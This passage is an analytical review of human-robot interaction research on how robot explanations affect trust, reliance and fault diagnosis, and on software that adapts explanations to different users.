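In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught a robot to open medicine bottles, including some with caps that a person must push or pinch while twisting. They recorded 64 demonstrations with a glove that measures force. The robot used these to learn a grammar of possible action sequences, such as approach, grasp, push and twist, and to predict the next action from the forces on its gripper. It can therefore show its planned steps (a symbolic explanation) or the forces on its gripper (a haptic explanation) while it works. A text summary might instead list three pushes and three twists as the key actions.

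People who watched the robot trusted it more when they saw comprehensive, real-time displays of its decisions than when they read text summaries. But the explanations that increased trust most did not necessarily come from the parts of the software that contributed most to opening the bottle. This complicates calibration, because a display can increase trust by showing a part that contributes little to the task.

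Edmonds and colleagues also asked participants to predict the robot's behaviour in new runs without explanations, which tests understanding better than a rating does. Their stated aim, however, was to find which explanations "best foster human trust". By that standard, an explanation would succeed even if it made people trust a robot that seldom opened the bottle. The study shows that trust increased, but not that it better matched the robot's ability. Because participants only watched the robot, the study also can't show which display would help an engineer correct its grip.

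A robot that fails most of its missions can also gain trust by explaining itself. Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, showed lay participants seven videos of a simulated robot inspecting a petrol station. Two missions succeeded and five failed. After each video, participants chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence in the answer. They then read the robot's explanation and answered again. Each person saw one of five kinds of explanation, and the researchers analysed 238 sets of responses. The examples here are shortened:

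| Content | Example | Change in correct answers | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | "I was going from A to B." | Almost none | Almost none |
| Action | "I couldn't follow my path." | Slightly down, not significant | Almost none |
| Action and context | "I couldn't follow my path because I was low on power." | Up | Up |
| Action and history | "I set off, slowed to a stop and couldn't go on." | Slightly down, not significant | Up |
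| Action, history and context | "I set off, then slowed to a stop because I was low on power." | Up | Up |

In this experiment, adding context deepened the explanations and helped people identify the fault. Adding history mostly made the explanations longer, and history without context made people more confident in their answers but didn't help them identify the fault. A maintenance worker who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may be worse off than one who knows she is guessing.

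The gain in correct answers may not mean that people understood the robot much better, since anyone who reads that it was low on power can pick "low battery" from a list. The robot's explanations were also always true, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have noticed a false one.

Trust was highest with the explanation that combined history and context, and significantly higher than with the goal or the action alone. Every group watched the same failures, so the extra trust didn't come from better performance by the robot. Some of it might be justified if knowing about the battery lets people prevent the next failure, but the experiment didn't test this. People also identified faults better when the explanation included context. Robb and colleagues suggest that expert operators might find the long explanations too wordy, but they tested no experts.

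Explanations may also help trust recover after a robot refuses a request. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot would not come to help with a fire for 30 seconds because it was leading someone out of the building, which the players couldn't see. Half of them read only "I'm busy." The other half read that the robot first had to help someone evacuate. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game:

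| Mean trust | Before the refusal | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely, compared with only about half without the explanation. The groups' final trust levels differed significantly.

The evidence for better recovery rests on a single repeated question. A longer trust questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, gives less support. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. Only the first drop was significant, but the two drops are too similar to show a difference between the groups.

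Players who remained suspicious arguably trusted the robot too little, since it had a good reason for refusing. But a robot that made up an evacuation might have won back just as much trust. Webb and colleagues did not vary the robot's reliability or the truth of its explanation, and players had to call it for some fires whether they trusted it or not. The study therefore shows only that trust increased, though this robot may have deserved it. The researchers report the players' ages and genders, but not whether any were engineers.

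### Explanations that leave trust unchanged

Explanations don't always raise trust, and sometimes they shouldn't. *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which two simulated humanoid robots played Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, a harder version of noughts and crosses on nine linked boards. Both robots used the same learned strategy. In two of the three groups, one robot explained its moves, for instance by saying it had blocked its opponent, while the other only announced them. In the third group, neither robot explained its moves. The 92 participants watched three short excerpts and bet on the winner of each game.

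People rated the robot that explained its moves as more human-like and, to some extent, livelier, but not as more intelligent or competent. Across the two groups with an explaining robot, that robot received 90 of the 183 bets, or 49%. Both robots were equally able, so people with well-calibrated trust would have split their bets evenly, but so would people who ignored the explanations. The study therefore doesn't show that explanations increased trust or made it better match the robots' ability.

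The explanations didn't sway the bets, and they shouldn't have, because they weren't faithful. Software with 12 hand-written rules produced a justification for each move after the learned strategy had chosen it. Even the group without explanations favoured the red robot, placing 57 of 93 bets on it and 36 on the blue one. Ambsdorf and colleagues suggest that the red robot's colour, slightly higher voice, seat or particular moves in the excerpts may explain this.

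Of the 92 participants, 48 had a professional connection to computer science. They count as technical participants, but the paper doesn't identify any as robot engineers or compare their answers with the other participants' answers.

An explanation may also do little for trust if people object to what the robot did. Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, told 20 people that no robot should cross a taped line about a metre from their chair. While they worked on a puzzle, Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, came over to "scan" their progress, which required crossing the line. Each person experienced four versions, covering every combination of whether Pepper asked permission before crossing and whether it gave an explanation.

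Participants trusted the robot significantly more when they could give it permission, but explanations had no significant effect on trust, whether or not participants could give permission. In interviews, some participants said explanations helped them understand the robot's intentions. Others found the task too simple to need explaining, or objected that the explanation came only after the robot had crossed. One said the reason eased his discomfort, but he still wouldn't accept the behaviour.

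His reaction seems reasonable. The robot had broken the one rule that participants knew, and knowing why it did so doesn't mean it will respect the line next time. Lower trust in the robot that crossed without asking fits its behaviour, but the explanations did not produce that lower trust. With only 20 participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

Nine of the 20 participants had technical occupations, including a software engineer and someone in telecommunications engineering, but none was listed as a robot engineer. Trust did not differ significantly between these nine and the other eleven, although groups this small could reveal only a large difference.

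Some participants thought an explanation before the crossing would have helped. This fits a study by LeMasurier and colleagues (2024), in which people rated a system that predicts problems and explains them in advance as more trustworthy and intelligent than one that explains failures after they occur. But predicting problems is useful in itself, so the timing of the explanation may not be the only reason for the higher trust.

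Giving a reason that doesn't suit a robot may even reduce people's trust in it. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) asked 292 American adults to imagine that a person or a small humanoid robot offered them a cookie, in some cases with two dollars for eating it. Both explained that they had been eating with friends and had cookies left over. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the plausibility of this reason at 5.45 for the person and 2.75 for the robot. The less plausible they found the reason, the more they suspected bad intentions, the less they trusted whoever made the offer, and the less often they accepted the cookie.

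Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility but did not vary it, so it is uncertain whether plausibility raised trust. People who already like robots may both find their claims more plausible and trust them more. In Kopecka, Such and Luck's survey, people with a positive attitude gave higher ratings even to the empty explanations. Lebrun and colleagues' result links implausible reasons to lower trust but doesn't show whether the trust was well placed. People have good reason to be suspicious of a robot that claims to have eaten cookies, but a robot could avoid that suspicion by telling a plausible lie. The researchers recruited participants to represent the US population, and the paper doesn't mention any engineers among them.

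### Following a robot in an emergency

Trust ratings also don't show what people will do. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) studied people's choices in a simulated office. A robot first led each participant to a meeting room by a roundabout route, including a figure of eight around some cubicles, to show that it could make mistakes. In the emergency that followed, a simulated crowd ran left while the robot pointed right, and participants had limited time to get out.

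In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, where the robot gave no message, 78% of people followed the crowd and 12% followed the robot. The new experiment tested four messages on about 60 people each:

| The robot's message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (earlier experiment) | 11.9% |
| An invitation to follow | 22.0% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25.0% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 31.7% |
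| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44.1% |

"Because I am a robot" is phrased as a reason but tells people nothing they can't see. The abstract claims that even uninformative explanations make people more likely to follow a robot, but this message did not differ significantly from the plain invitation or from silence. Only the last two messages did significantly better than silence, and only the last did significantly better than the plain invitation. The paper's conclusion is more careful and leaves the effect of uninformative messages to future work.

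The most persuasive reason was misleading, because both exits were equally far away. It nearly quadrupled the share of people who followed a robot that had just led them in circles. But neither exit was better, so nobody could make a wrong choice, and the experiment doesn't show whether the added compliance was appropriate. The silent group also came from a separate experiment, so the comparison with it is less reliable than comparisons among the four messages.

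Across the four groups, 47% of participants reported choosing the robot's guidance, but only about 31% ended up in the corridor to its exit. Some may have started to follow the robot and then changed their minds. Even so, a questionnaire alone would have overestimated how many reached the robot's exit.

Nayyar and colleagues also compared the short message about the closest exit with a longer one, in which the robot described the emergency, its training and its camera. The longer message did not persuade more people, and it added about seven seconds to the evacuation. Participants in both experiments were Mechanical Turk workers, and the paper doesn't report whether any were engineers. The researchers had planned to repeat the test with physical robots but postponed it because of the pandemic.

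### Leaving a robot unwatched

People can also rely on a robot by doing something else while it works. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) asked 60 people to play the computer game Snake while a small robot called Cozmo crossed a large illustrated map. Participants had to press a button if the robot entered certain squares, such as those showing comets on a map of space. Half of them were also told that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. Each person supervised three runs of about a minute each, and the robot entered one of those squares in two of the runs.

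The researchers inferred how long people left the robot unwatched from how they played the game, rather than timing it. They assumed that someone who presses more keys and loses fewer lives is watching the robot less. Explanations made no overall difference to either measure. People who had heard the explanation seemed to play better on the first two maps, but the advantage had gone by the third. The change across maps was statistically significant, but the differences on individual maps were not.

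Rosenthal and Carter conclude that an explanation can counteract the novelty of an unfamiliar robot. That is plausible, since a supervisor who knows what a robot should avoid may not need to follow its every move. But every participant saw the maps in the same order, so differences between the maps could also have caused the pattern.

Both groups reported errors quickly and accurately, so any extra attention to the game did not make people miss them. But the explanation described a robot that avoids the squares, and the robot entered one in two runs out of three. If the explanation did lead people to relax, the robot's behaviour gave them little reason to. The study offers tentative evidence that the explanation slightly increased reliance at first, but not that it made trust better calibrated.

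The explanation had no general effect on trust ratings either. In the paper's detailed results, errors clearly lowered ratings for trust, reliability and dependability, although its introduction reports that the surveys showed no difference in trust when the robot made errors. The participants came from a university's recruitment website for the local community, and the paper doesn't state whether any were engineers.

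### Explanations from reliable and faulty robots

The best evidence on calibration comes from a research group that varied a robot's ability and recorded how people used its advice. In Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, participants searched simulated towns with a robot scout. At each building, the robot used a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone to judge whether it was safe. Participants then decided whether to put on protective gear. Putting on and taking off the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and sent them back to the start of the mission.

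One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that sometimes missed armed gunmen, so it occasionally called a dangerous building safe. Some participants heard only the verdict. Others also heard what the three sensors had detected, or how confident the robot was, for example 78%. The robot generated these messages from its decision-making model, which represents uncertainty as probabilities.

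A companion paper by the same authors, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), adds a version that reported only the chemical sensor and the camera. Its other results largely repeat those of the first paper, so the two are not independent evidence. These are the averages for the faulty robot:

| | Verdict only | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
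|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Advice followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

The three-sensor and confidence explanations significantly improved trust, decisions and mission success, but the two-sensor explanation improved none of them. Without the microphone, only the broken camera could reveal a gunman. Participants might suspect the camera was faulty, but they could not tell which buildings were dangerous. The microphone could alert them to a suspicious conversation in a building where the camera had found nobody. Conflicting readings also lowered the confidence figure, which gave participants a similar clue.

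The faulty robot gave wrong advice at about one building in six, so someone who always obeyed would have been right about 83% of the time. People who heard only its verdict did worse than that, and those who heard the three-sensor or confidence explanations did better. To do better, they must have rejected some of the wrong advice while following most of the right advice, which is evidence that their trust better matched the robot's reliability. Overall compliance did not differ significantly between explanations, so measuring it alone would have missed this effect.

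Trust ratings alone would have suggested the opposite conclusion. With confidence explanations, people rated the faulty robot at 6.15 and the perfect one at 6.18, so they apparently no longer distinguished between the two. But the explanations had also made the faulty robot more useful, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why people trusted it more. People may have been rating how well they could work with the robot rather than how often it was right.

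With the perfect robot, explanations made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured. People made correct decisions 93.4% of the time when given only the robot's verdict and 87.8% when also given confidence figures. The gap may be due to chance, but a confidence figure of only 78% could plausibly lead some people to reject correct advice.

The larger analysis excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations. If people who struggled were more likely to drop out, the explanations would look more effective than they were. The participants were again Mechanical Turk workers. A few had worked with a robot or similar automated teammate before, but neither paper reports any engineers among its participants.

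### The follow-up with military students

The group's follow-up, *Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), shows even more clearly that trust ratings and reliance can diverge. Its 61 participants were students at a US military school, with an average age of 19. Each completed eight missions with different versions of the robot, which gave wrong advice at three of the 15 buildings in every mission. Half of the versions stated their confidence.

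| | Verdict only | With confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Advice followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69.0% | 85.1% |
| Felt understanding, from 1 to 7 | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Named the faulty part | 41.4% | 27.5% |

When the robot stated its confidence, the students reported trusting it more but followed it less. Wang and colleagues suggest that, without explanations, students obeyed the robot too often, were worse off as a result and therefore rated it poorly. A researcher who used the ratings to measure reliance would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

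Wang and colleagues point out that the students followed 78.9% of the advice from a robot that was right 80% of the time. Group C in the warehouse shows that such a match proves little by itself. The students' 85.1% rate of correct decisions is stronger evidence, since obeying the robot every time would have given 80%. If each decision was simply right or wrong, the averages imply that students who saw only the verdict must have followed about 86% of the right advice and practically all of the wrong advice, while those given confidence figures followed about 90% of the right advice and 35% of the wrong advice.

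The other design changes mattered much less. In half of the versions, the robot admitted its mistakes and promised to learn from them, but this had no significant effect overall. Students trusted a dog-like robot less than a machine-like one in the first mission, but not in the second. They seem to have judged the robot by its looks only until they had worked with it.

These benefits depend on the confidence figure dropping when the robot is likely to be wrong, so Pagliarani and colleagues recommend checking robots' confidence estimates against their observed accuracy. In Cruz and colleagues' experiments, the percentages fall as the goal gets further away, which could lead people to reject good advice about a long but safe route. A robot that stated high confidence in its mistakes might do even more harm, but neither the original experiments nor the follow-up tested one.

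The results on understanding matter most to engineers. Confidence explanations made the students feel they understood the robot better, but fewer of them could name the part that needed repair. Wang and colleagues suspect that students who received only the verdict had to work out what was wrong with the robot, whereas the others could rely on the number. A confidence figure of 78% can help someone decide when to put on protective gear, but it doesn't show that the camera is broken.

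The three-sensor explanation might serve both purposes, because it shows which reading conflicts with the others. In the 2016 experiments, it did not differ significantly from the confidence figure in how well it supported decisions. But those experiments didn't test fault-finding, and the follow-up tested it without the sensor explanation. The follow-up also doesn't report any engineers among its students, so it is unknown whether sensor readings would help an engineer find the broken camera as well as they helped lay users avoid the gunmen.

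## Tests of systems that adapt explanations to the listener

Software that gives users and engineers different explanations of the same event must find the true cause and word it for the listener. Suppose a chair blocked the robot with the mug, but the software gives the height of the shelf as the cause. "The shelf is too high for me" suits a lay user and "target outside joint limits" suits an engineer, but both people will look in the wrong place. If the software finds the right cause but tells the lay user that "base clearance exceeds reach by 5 centimetres", she may still not think of moving the chair.

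Researchers have mostly tested diagnosing a robot's failures separately from adapting explanations to the listener. The system with the best evidence on finding causes gives everyone the same wording, while the systems that adapt their wording either were given the cause by the researchers or had no failure to diagnose.

### Finding the cause

Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, built an explanation system for a wheeled home robot. The robot can drive between rooms, speak, ask people for help and recommend a pizza, and a task planner combines these skills to carry out requests. Each of the five modules has its own explainer:

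| Module | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the request, the plan and the status of each step |
| Navigation | A language model reads filtered navigation logs, with examples of common faults |
| Asking for help | A causal model finds what would have had to be different for the robot to get help |
| Speech | A fixed message reports that an utterance took too long |
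| Pizza recommender | A feature-importance method finds the ingredient that counted most |

When someone asks a question, a selector checks whether a skill failed or the plan was invalid, and if so calls the explainer for that module. Otherwise, a language model chooses an explainer based on the question. Users can therefore ask, for example, why the robot didn't go to the kitchen without knowing which module was responsible.

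Love and colleagues recreated 20 situations on the real robot, such as a blocked route or a potential helper who was too far away. They tested three versions of the task in each situation and asked three questions about each version, ranging from "What happened?" to "Why did it take you so long?", for a total of 180 combinations. They compared the system with a single language model that read all the logs, and with a version that ran all five explainers and used a language model to merge the answers.

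| | One selected explainer | Single language model | All explainers merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the true cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included something false | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Gave the true cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Mean time | 1.7 seconds | 7.9 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

The merged version usually found the cause, but about a quarter of its answers combined the true cause with a false claim. An engineer might check both against the logs, but a lay user would have no way to tell which to believe.

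The selected explainers outperformed the single model mainly at explaining failed attempts to get help, which accounted for eight of the 20 situations. The single model was competitive on the other skills, so a different mix of faults could produce a smaller gap. All three versions used a language model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and a stronger one might make fewer mistakes. Three of the researchers scored the answers without knowing which version had produced them, and disagreed on about 1%.

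The selector chose the right explainer in 179 of the 180 cases. In the remaining case, the plan had left out a trip to the living room, but the selector called the navigation explainer, which replied that it didn't have enough information. This reply was unhelpful but not misleading. Faults that start in one module and show up in another could be harder for the selector, and Love and colleagues acknowledge that their explainers depended little on one another.

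The study shows that the system can find causes, but not that it can adapt its explanations to the listener. The explanation "I couldn't navigate because the robot is charging" gets full marks whether the listener is a householder or an engineer. The design would allow different explainers for different types of user, but the researchers did not build these or test the explanations on users.

### How invented causes get into explanations

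A language model writes text that is likely to follow from its input. If the input doesn't contain the cause of a failure, the model can still produce one that often goes with that kind of failure, such as an obstacle or a bad plan. A question like "Why didn't you bring the coffee?" makes this more likely because it implies that there is a reason to find.

For example, the charging robot's navigation explainer correctly reported that charging disables autonomous driving. The planner's explainer has access to the plan and the steps that failed, but not to the navigation logs. The merged answer also gave a fault in the plan as a reason the robot skipped the kitchen, although the plan was fine. A listener could not tell from the wording that the first reason came from a log and the second was a guess. Love and colleagues found that the planner's explainer often introduced such non-existent problems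 when it ran alongside the others.

The single language model received all the information available to the specialized explainers, but more than a quarter of its answers still included something false. Love and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant material. A model needs the log that contains the cause, without too many others that suggest different causes.

Templates, which are fixed sentences with blanks for details, are safer than generated text but cover fewer situations. *Generating Explanations of Action Failures in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Thielstrom, Roque and colleagues, 2020) starts from a defined set of failure types. Such a system can't give a cause that nobody programmed, though it can still repeat a faulty sensor reading. It also can't explain a failure its designers didn't foresee. The home robot's speech template, for instance, covers only one kind of failure.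 A system that generates text can answer unexpected questions and adjust its wording, but someone has to make sure the content is true.

LeMasurier and colleagues (2024) used both templates and a language model to explain a robot's failures from its behaviour tree, a branching structure that sets out which actions the robot can take and in what order. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues instead combine a language model, for natural wording, with formal reasoning over an ontology, a structured description of concepts and their relations, to ground the content. In *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Scheltinga notes that language models often fail to explain robot logs consistently well, and proposes training an existing model further while changing few of its parameters. This training may improve the model's typical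 answer, but it can't supply a cause that the robot never recorded.

### Estimating expertise from feedback

Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp (2025), in *SNAPE-PM*, describe software that adapts an explanation while giving it. It teaches the board game Quarto, so it takes its facts from a prepared database and has no robot failure to diagnose. After each statement, the listener can click a positive or negative smiley, type a question or do nothing. The software uses these responses to estimate four traits:

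- expertise, which rises with positive feedback
- attentiveness, which rises with feedback of any kind
- cooperativeness, which rises with typed questions
- mental load, which rises when the listener types more slowly and deletes more than usual

Each estimate consists of probabilities for "low", "medium" and "high". The software updates them by Bayes' rule, multiplying each probability by how likely the latest response would be at that level and then rescaling so that they add up to 100%. Here is an example with invented numbers:

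| Expertise | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive click | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Estimate at the start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Estimate after a positive click | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% |
| Estimate after the next statement gets no click | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The actual software also allows for traits to change between statements.

The software uses these estimates to choose what to say next. It can state a rule plainly or compare it with a game such as chess. The listener's predicted understanding is ½ × (1 + E / 2c) after a plain statement and ½ × (1 + E² / c) after a comparison, where E is the estimated expertise from 0 to 1 and c is the complexity of the fact. The two are equal when E is 0.5, so comparisons should work better above that level and plain statements below it. Mental load limits how much the software says at once. At a load of 0.6 out of 1, it aims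 for two simple facts or one that is twice as complex.

Robrecht and colleagues ran 140 simulated explanations for each of five artificial listeners. The explanation took an average of 135 rounds for a listener who gave frequent, mostly positive feedback and 482 for one who gave frequent, mostly negative feedback. Few people would sit through an explanation of either length. The software gave the first listener mostly new facts and the second mostly repetition and elaboration. But it used more comparisons than plain statements for all four listeners with consistent behaviour, even the two whose average estimated expertise was slightly below 0.5.

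The fifth listener changed its behaviour every 30 rounds. Its settings imply that it gave positive feedback after about 21% of statements when it was quick to understand but inattentive, and after 27% when it was slow but attentive. Software that infers expertise from positive feedback can therefore mistake an engineer who reads in silence for a novice, and might give them the beginner's explanation.

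Real people may often be this quiet. In earlier studies that Robrecht and colleagues cite, listeners gave substantive feedback, such as questions, up to 60% of the time to a human explainer but no more than about 10% to an artificial one. The nursing staff in Spain also rarely used their robot's explanation button.

In the simulations, different listeners get different explanations. This doesn't show that anyone learns the game better as a result, because the software calculates the listeners' understanding with its own formulas. Robrecht and colleagues report that an earlier version helped real people understand, and they plan an online study of the new one.

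### Remembering what a user has heard

Someone who has used a robot for weeks shouldn't have to hear the same explanation in full every time. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, therefore give the robot a list of what it has already told each user. Their best-performing version works like this:

1. A language model writes a full explanation.
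2. The software searches the user's list for facts related to that explanation, such as "The robot can be obstructed by obstacles."
3. It estimates how likely the user is to remember each one.
4. If it found any related facts, a second language model call shortens the explanation. Otherwise, the user gets the full version.
5. A language model extracts what the user should have learned from the explanation and adds it to the list.

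The estimate in step 3 uses a forgetting curve, P = e^(−λt), where P is the probability that the user remembers the fact, t is the time since the robot explained it, and λ is the rate of forgetting. If λ is 0.02 per day, P is 87% after a week and 55% after 30 days. Designers can choose a different λ for some users, such as older people.

Gebellí and colleagues tested this on simulated conversations with a kitchen robot and the hospital patrol robot. Each imaginary user heard about two topics, then asked about one of them or a new one after a week or a month. The table shows how much shorter the later explanation was than one for a user with an empty list:

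| How the software used the list | Known topic, 1 week | Known topic, 1 month | New topic, 1 week | New topic, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the whole list to a single language model | 66% | 60% | 65% | 54% |
| Searched it using the user's question | 35% | 29% | 32% | 25% |
| Searched it using the full explanation | 39% | 26% | 3% | 4% |

Only the last method left explanations of new topics mostly intact. After a week, the language model given the whole list shortened explanations of unfamiliar topics almost as much as those of familiar ones. Searching by question worked poorly because a question like "Why didn't you pick the apple?" could be about an apple the robot couldn't reach or one it couldn't see. Even the best method found only about half of the relevant facts on the list.

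The researchers gave the software the true causes, so the test doesn't show whether it can diagnose them itself. They checked a tenth of the explanations by hand and found them truthful, as they expected with such carefully prepared input. They also measured the length of the explanations, but length doesn't show whether the software left out the right details.

A more basic problem is that the list records what the robot explained, not what the user understood. The forgetting curve starts at 100%, but the nursing staff misunderstood many of their robot's features even just after a tutorial on them. Software like this might shorten an explanation that a confused nurse needs to hear again. It would also start with an empty list for an engineer who wrote the navigation code, and so explain blocked paths to her in full. Model reconciliation requires a model of the listener's beliefs, and a record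 of past conversations is only a rough substitute for one. Gebellí and colleagues plan to test whether shorter explanations make the robot easier to use without reducing people's understanding.

### Explanations written for types of reader

The software in *Mind the Prompt* explains plans for teams of robots and people, such as which robot should lay the foundations of a building. It sorts readers into AI experts, domain experts (in finance or administration) and non-experts. It then chooses the combination of tone, format and level of detail that a reader of that type is most likely to accept, based on past feedback and a prediction of the reader's attention and understanding. A language model writes the explanation following those instructions.

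The software estimates how often readers accept a format by adding one to the number of acceptances and dividing by the total number of responses plus two. In the paper's worked example, AI experts have accepted 29 explanations written as paragraphs and rejected 8, which gives 30/39, or 77%. Later, when the totals reach 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, the estimate falls to 38% and the software switches to step-by-step lists.

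Five computer scientists then guessed which type of reader each explanation was for. In the construction case, they were right 49.8% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance among three types. According to the paper's summary, explanations for AI experts were the easiest to recognize, but the figures for the construction case are 55% for domain experts, 44% for AI experts and 36.7% for non-experts. None of the five had expertise in finance. The guesses are also only indirect evidence that the adaptation works, because lay readers don't need to recognize that a text is meant for them as long as they understand it.

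A separate survey of 32 people suggests that explanations designed to be detailed don't always seem detailed to experts. In the construction case, 19 AI and domain experts received an explanation that was supposed to be highly detailed, and 12 of them called it a summary. All participants could then choose their own settings and get a new version, but they didn't always like the result better. Among the 13 non-experts, six gave the level of detail a higher rating than before and six gave it a lower one. The 15 AI experts benefited more from choosing a format, as nine gave higher ratings and one gave a lower rating.

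The evaluation did not check whether the explanations described the plans correctly. The software also learns only from whether people accept its explanations, which would be a good guide if they tended to accept the ones that helped them most.

### What people like and what prevents mistakes

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2024), Silva, Schrum and colleagues tested that assumption with a simulated self-driving car. At each junction in a small city, an assistant suggested a turn and explained why, and participants then chose the car's direction. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The researchers told participants that the explanation for a wrong suggestion would mention something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio. For example, "Turn right because clear skies could impair our cameras" meant that right was the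 wrong way.

The explanations came in three formats: a sentence, a feature-importance map of the camera image and a decision tree. The researchers made all of them by hand, so the experiment tested only how people used explanations in which flaws were a reliable sign of bad advice.

In the first study, 30 people used each format for three trips:

- They preferred sentences to maps, and maps to trees.
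- They accepted significantly less wrong advice with sentences than with maps.
- They took longer to read trees than the other two formats, but were least likely to make several mistakes in a row with them.

The researchers found no sign that people performed best with the format they liked most. According to the paper's introduction, people made fewer mistakes with sentences than with either of the other formats, but the detailed results on wrong advice show a significant advantage only over maps. Sentences may also have had an unfair advantage, because there were only six and some participants found it easier to memorize the correct ones than to apply the rule. For the second study, Silva and colleagues increased the number of sentences to 47 and made the other formats more complex. A pilot with 12 people showed no significant change in the pattern.

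Some participants understood the explanation and recognized bad advice, but followed it anyway. For example, when the destination was to the left and the assistant wrongly suggested turning left, they sometimes turned left, hoping the advice would be right this time.

In the second study, software chose the format at every junction. It kept two sets of probabilities for each person, one based on whether they wanted to see a format again and the other on their wrong turns with it. The balanced strategy combined them:

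d_B = λ × d_P + (1 − λ) × d_T

Here d_P favours formats the person likes, d_T favours formats that keep them from making mistakes, and λ sets the balance. A neural network predicts which way the person will go. If it gives a 90% probability to the correct turn, λ is 0.9. If it gives an 80% probability to a wrong turn, λ is 0.2. For someone who likes sentences but makes fewer mistakes with trees, the result might look like this:

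| | Sentence | Map | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on preference (d_P) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Based on mistakes (d_T) | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Combined, correct turn likely (λ = 0.9) | 57% | 28% | 15% |
| Combined, wrong turn likely (λ = 0.2) | 36% | 14% | 50% |

The system mostly gives the person sentences when little is at stake, and is much more likely to give them a tree when they are about to make a mistake.

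Sixty people each tried the balanced strategy and one alternative:

| Alternative | People | Wrong advice accepted with the balanced strategy | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random format | 12 | Significantly less | Balanced strategy rated higher afterwards |
| Preference only | 12 | Significantly less | Alternative got more "yes" votes during the trips, with no significant difference afterwards |
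| Mistakes only | 24 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sentences only | 12 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Software that followed people's preferences therefore earned more approval at the junctions but led them to accept more wrong advice, and they took more unnecessary steps to reach their destination. Looking back on the trips, people did not rate this software significantly better at accommodating their preferences. They also did not rate the strategy based only on mistakes, which ignored their votes, significantly worse than the balanced one. Silva and colleagues conclude that people cared more about completing the task than about getting the format they asked for.

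These results need replication. The significant differences have p-values between about 0.02 and 0.04, and most comparisons involved only 12 people. A sample that small is also not enough to support the paper's conclusion that the balanced strategy will not do worse than the best single format. Most participants were university students, and the paper does not compare engineers with lay users.

The balanced strategy also had the advantage of access to the best turn at every junction, information a real robot would seldom have. It used this to detect when someone was about to make a mistake. An assistant with that information could just recommend the right turn. Silva and colleagues suggest that satellite navigation could provide the correct route, but a household robot has no comparable source of information about why its arm stopped.

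Preference is easier to measure, since a robot can ask for a thumbs-up after every explanation. But people usually rate an explanation before they know whether it is right. Suppose a worn joint stops the arm from reaching the shelf, and the robot says a chair is in the way. The owner finds this explanation clear and approves it, then moves the chair, and the arm stops again. Software that learns only from her approval would count the explanation as a success and give it more often. To learn from the mistake, it would also have to record that moving the chair didn't help.
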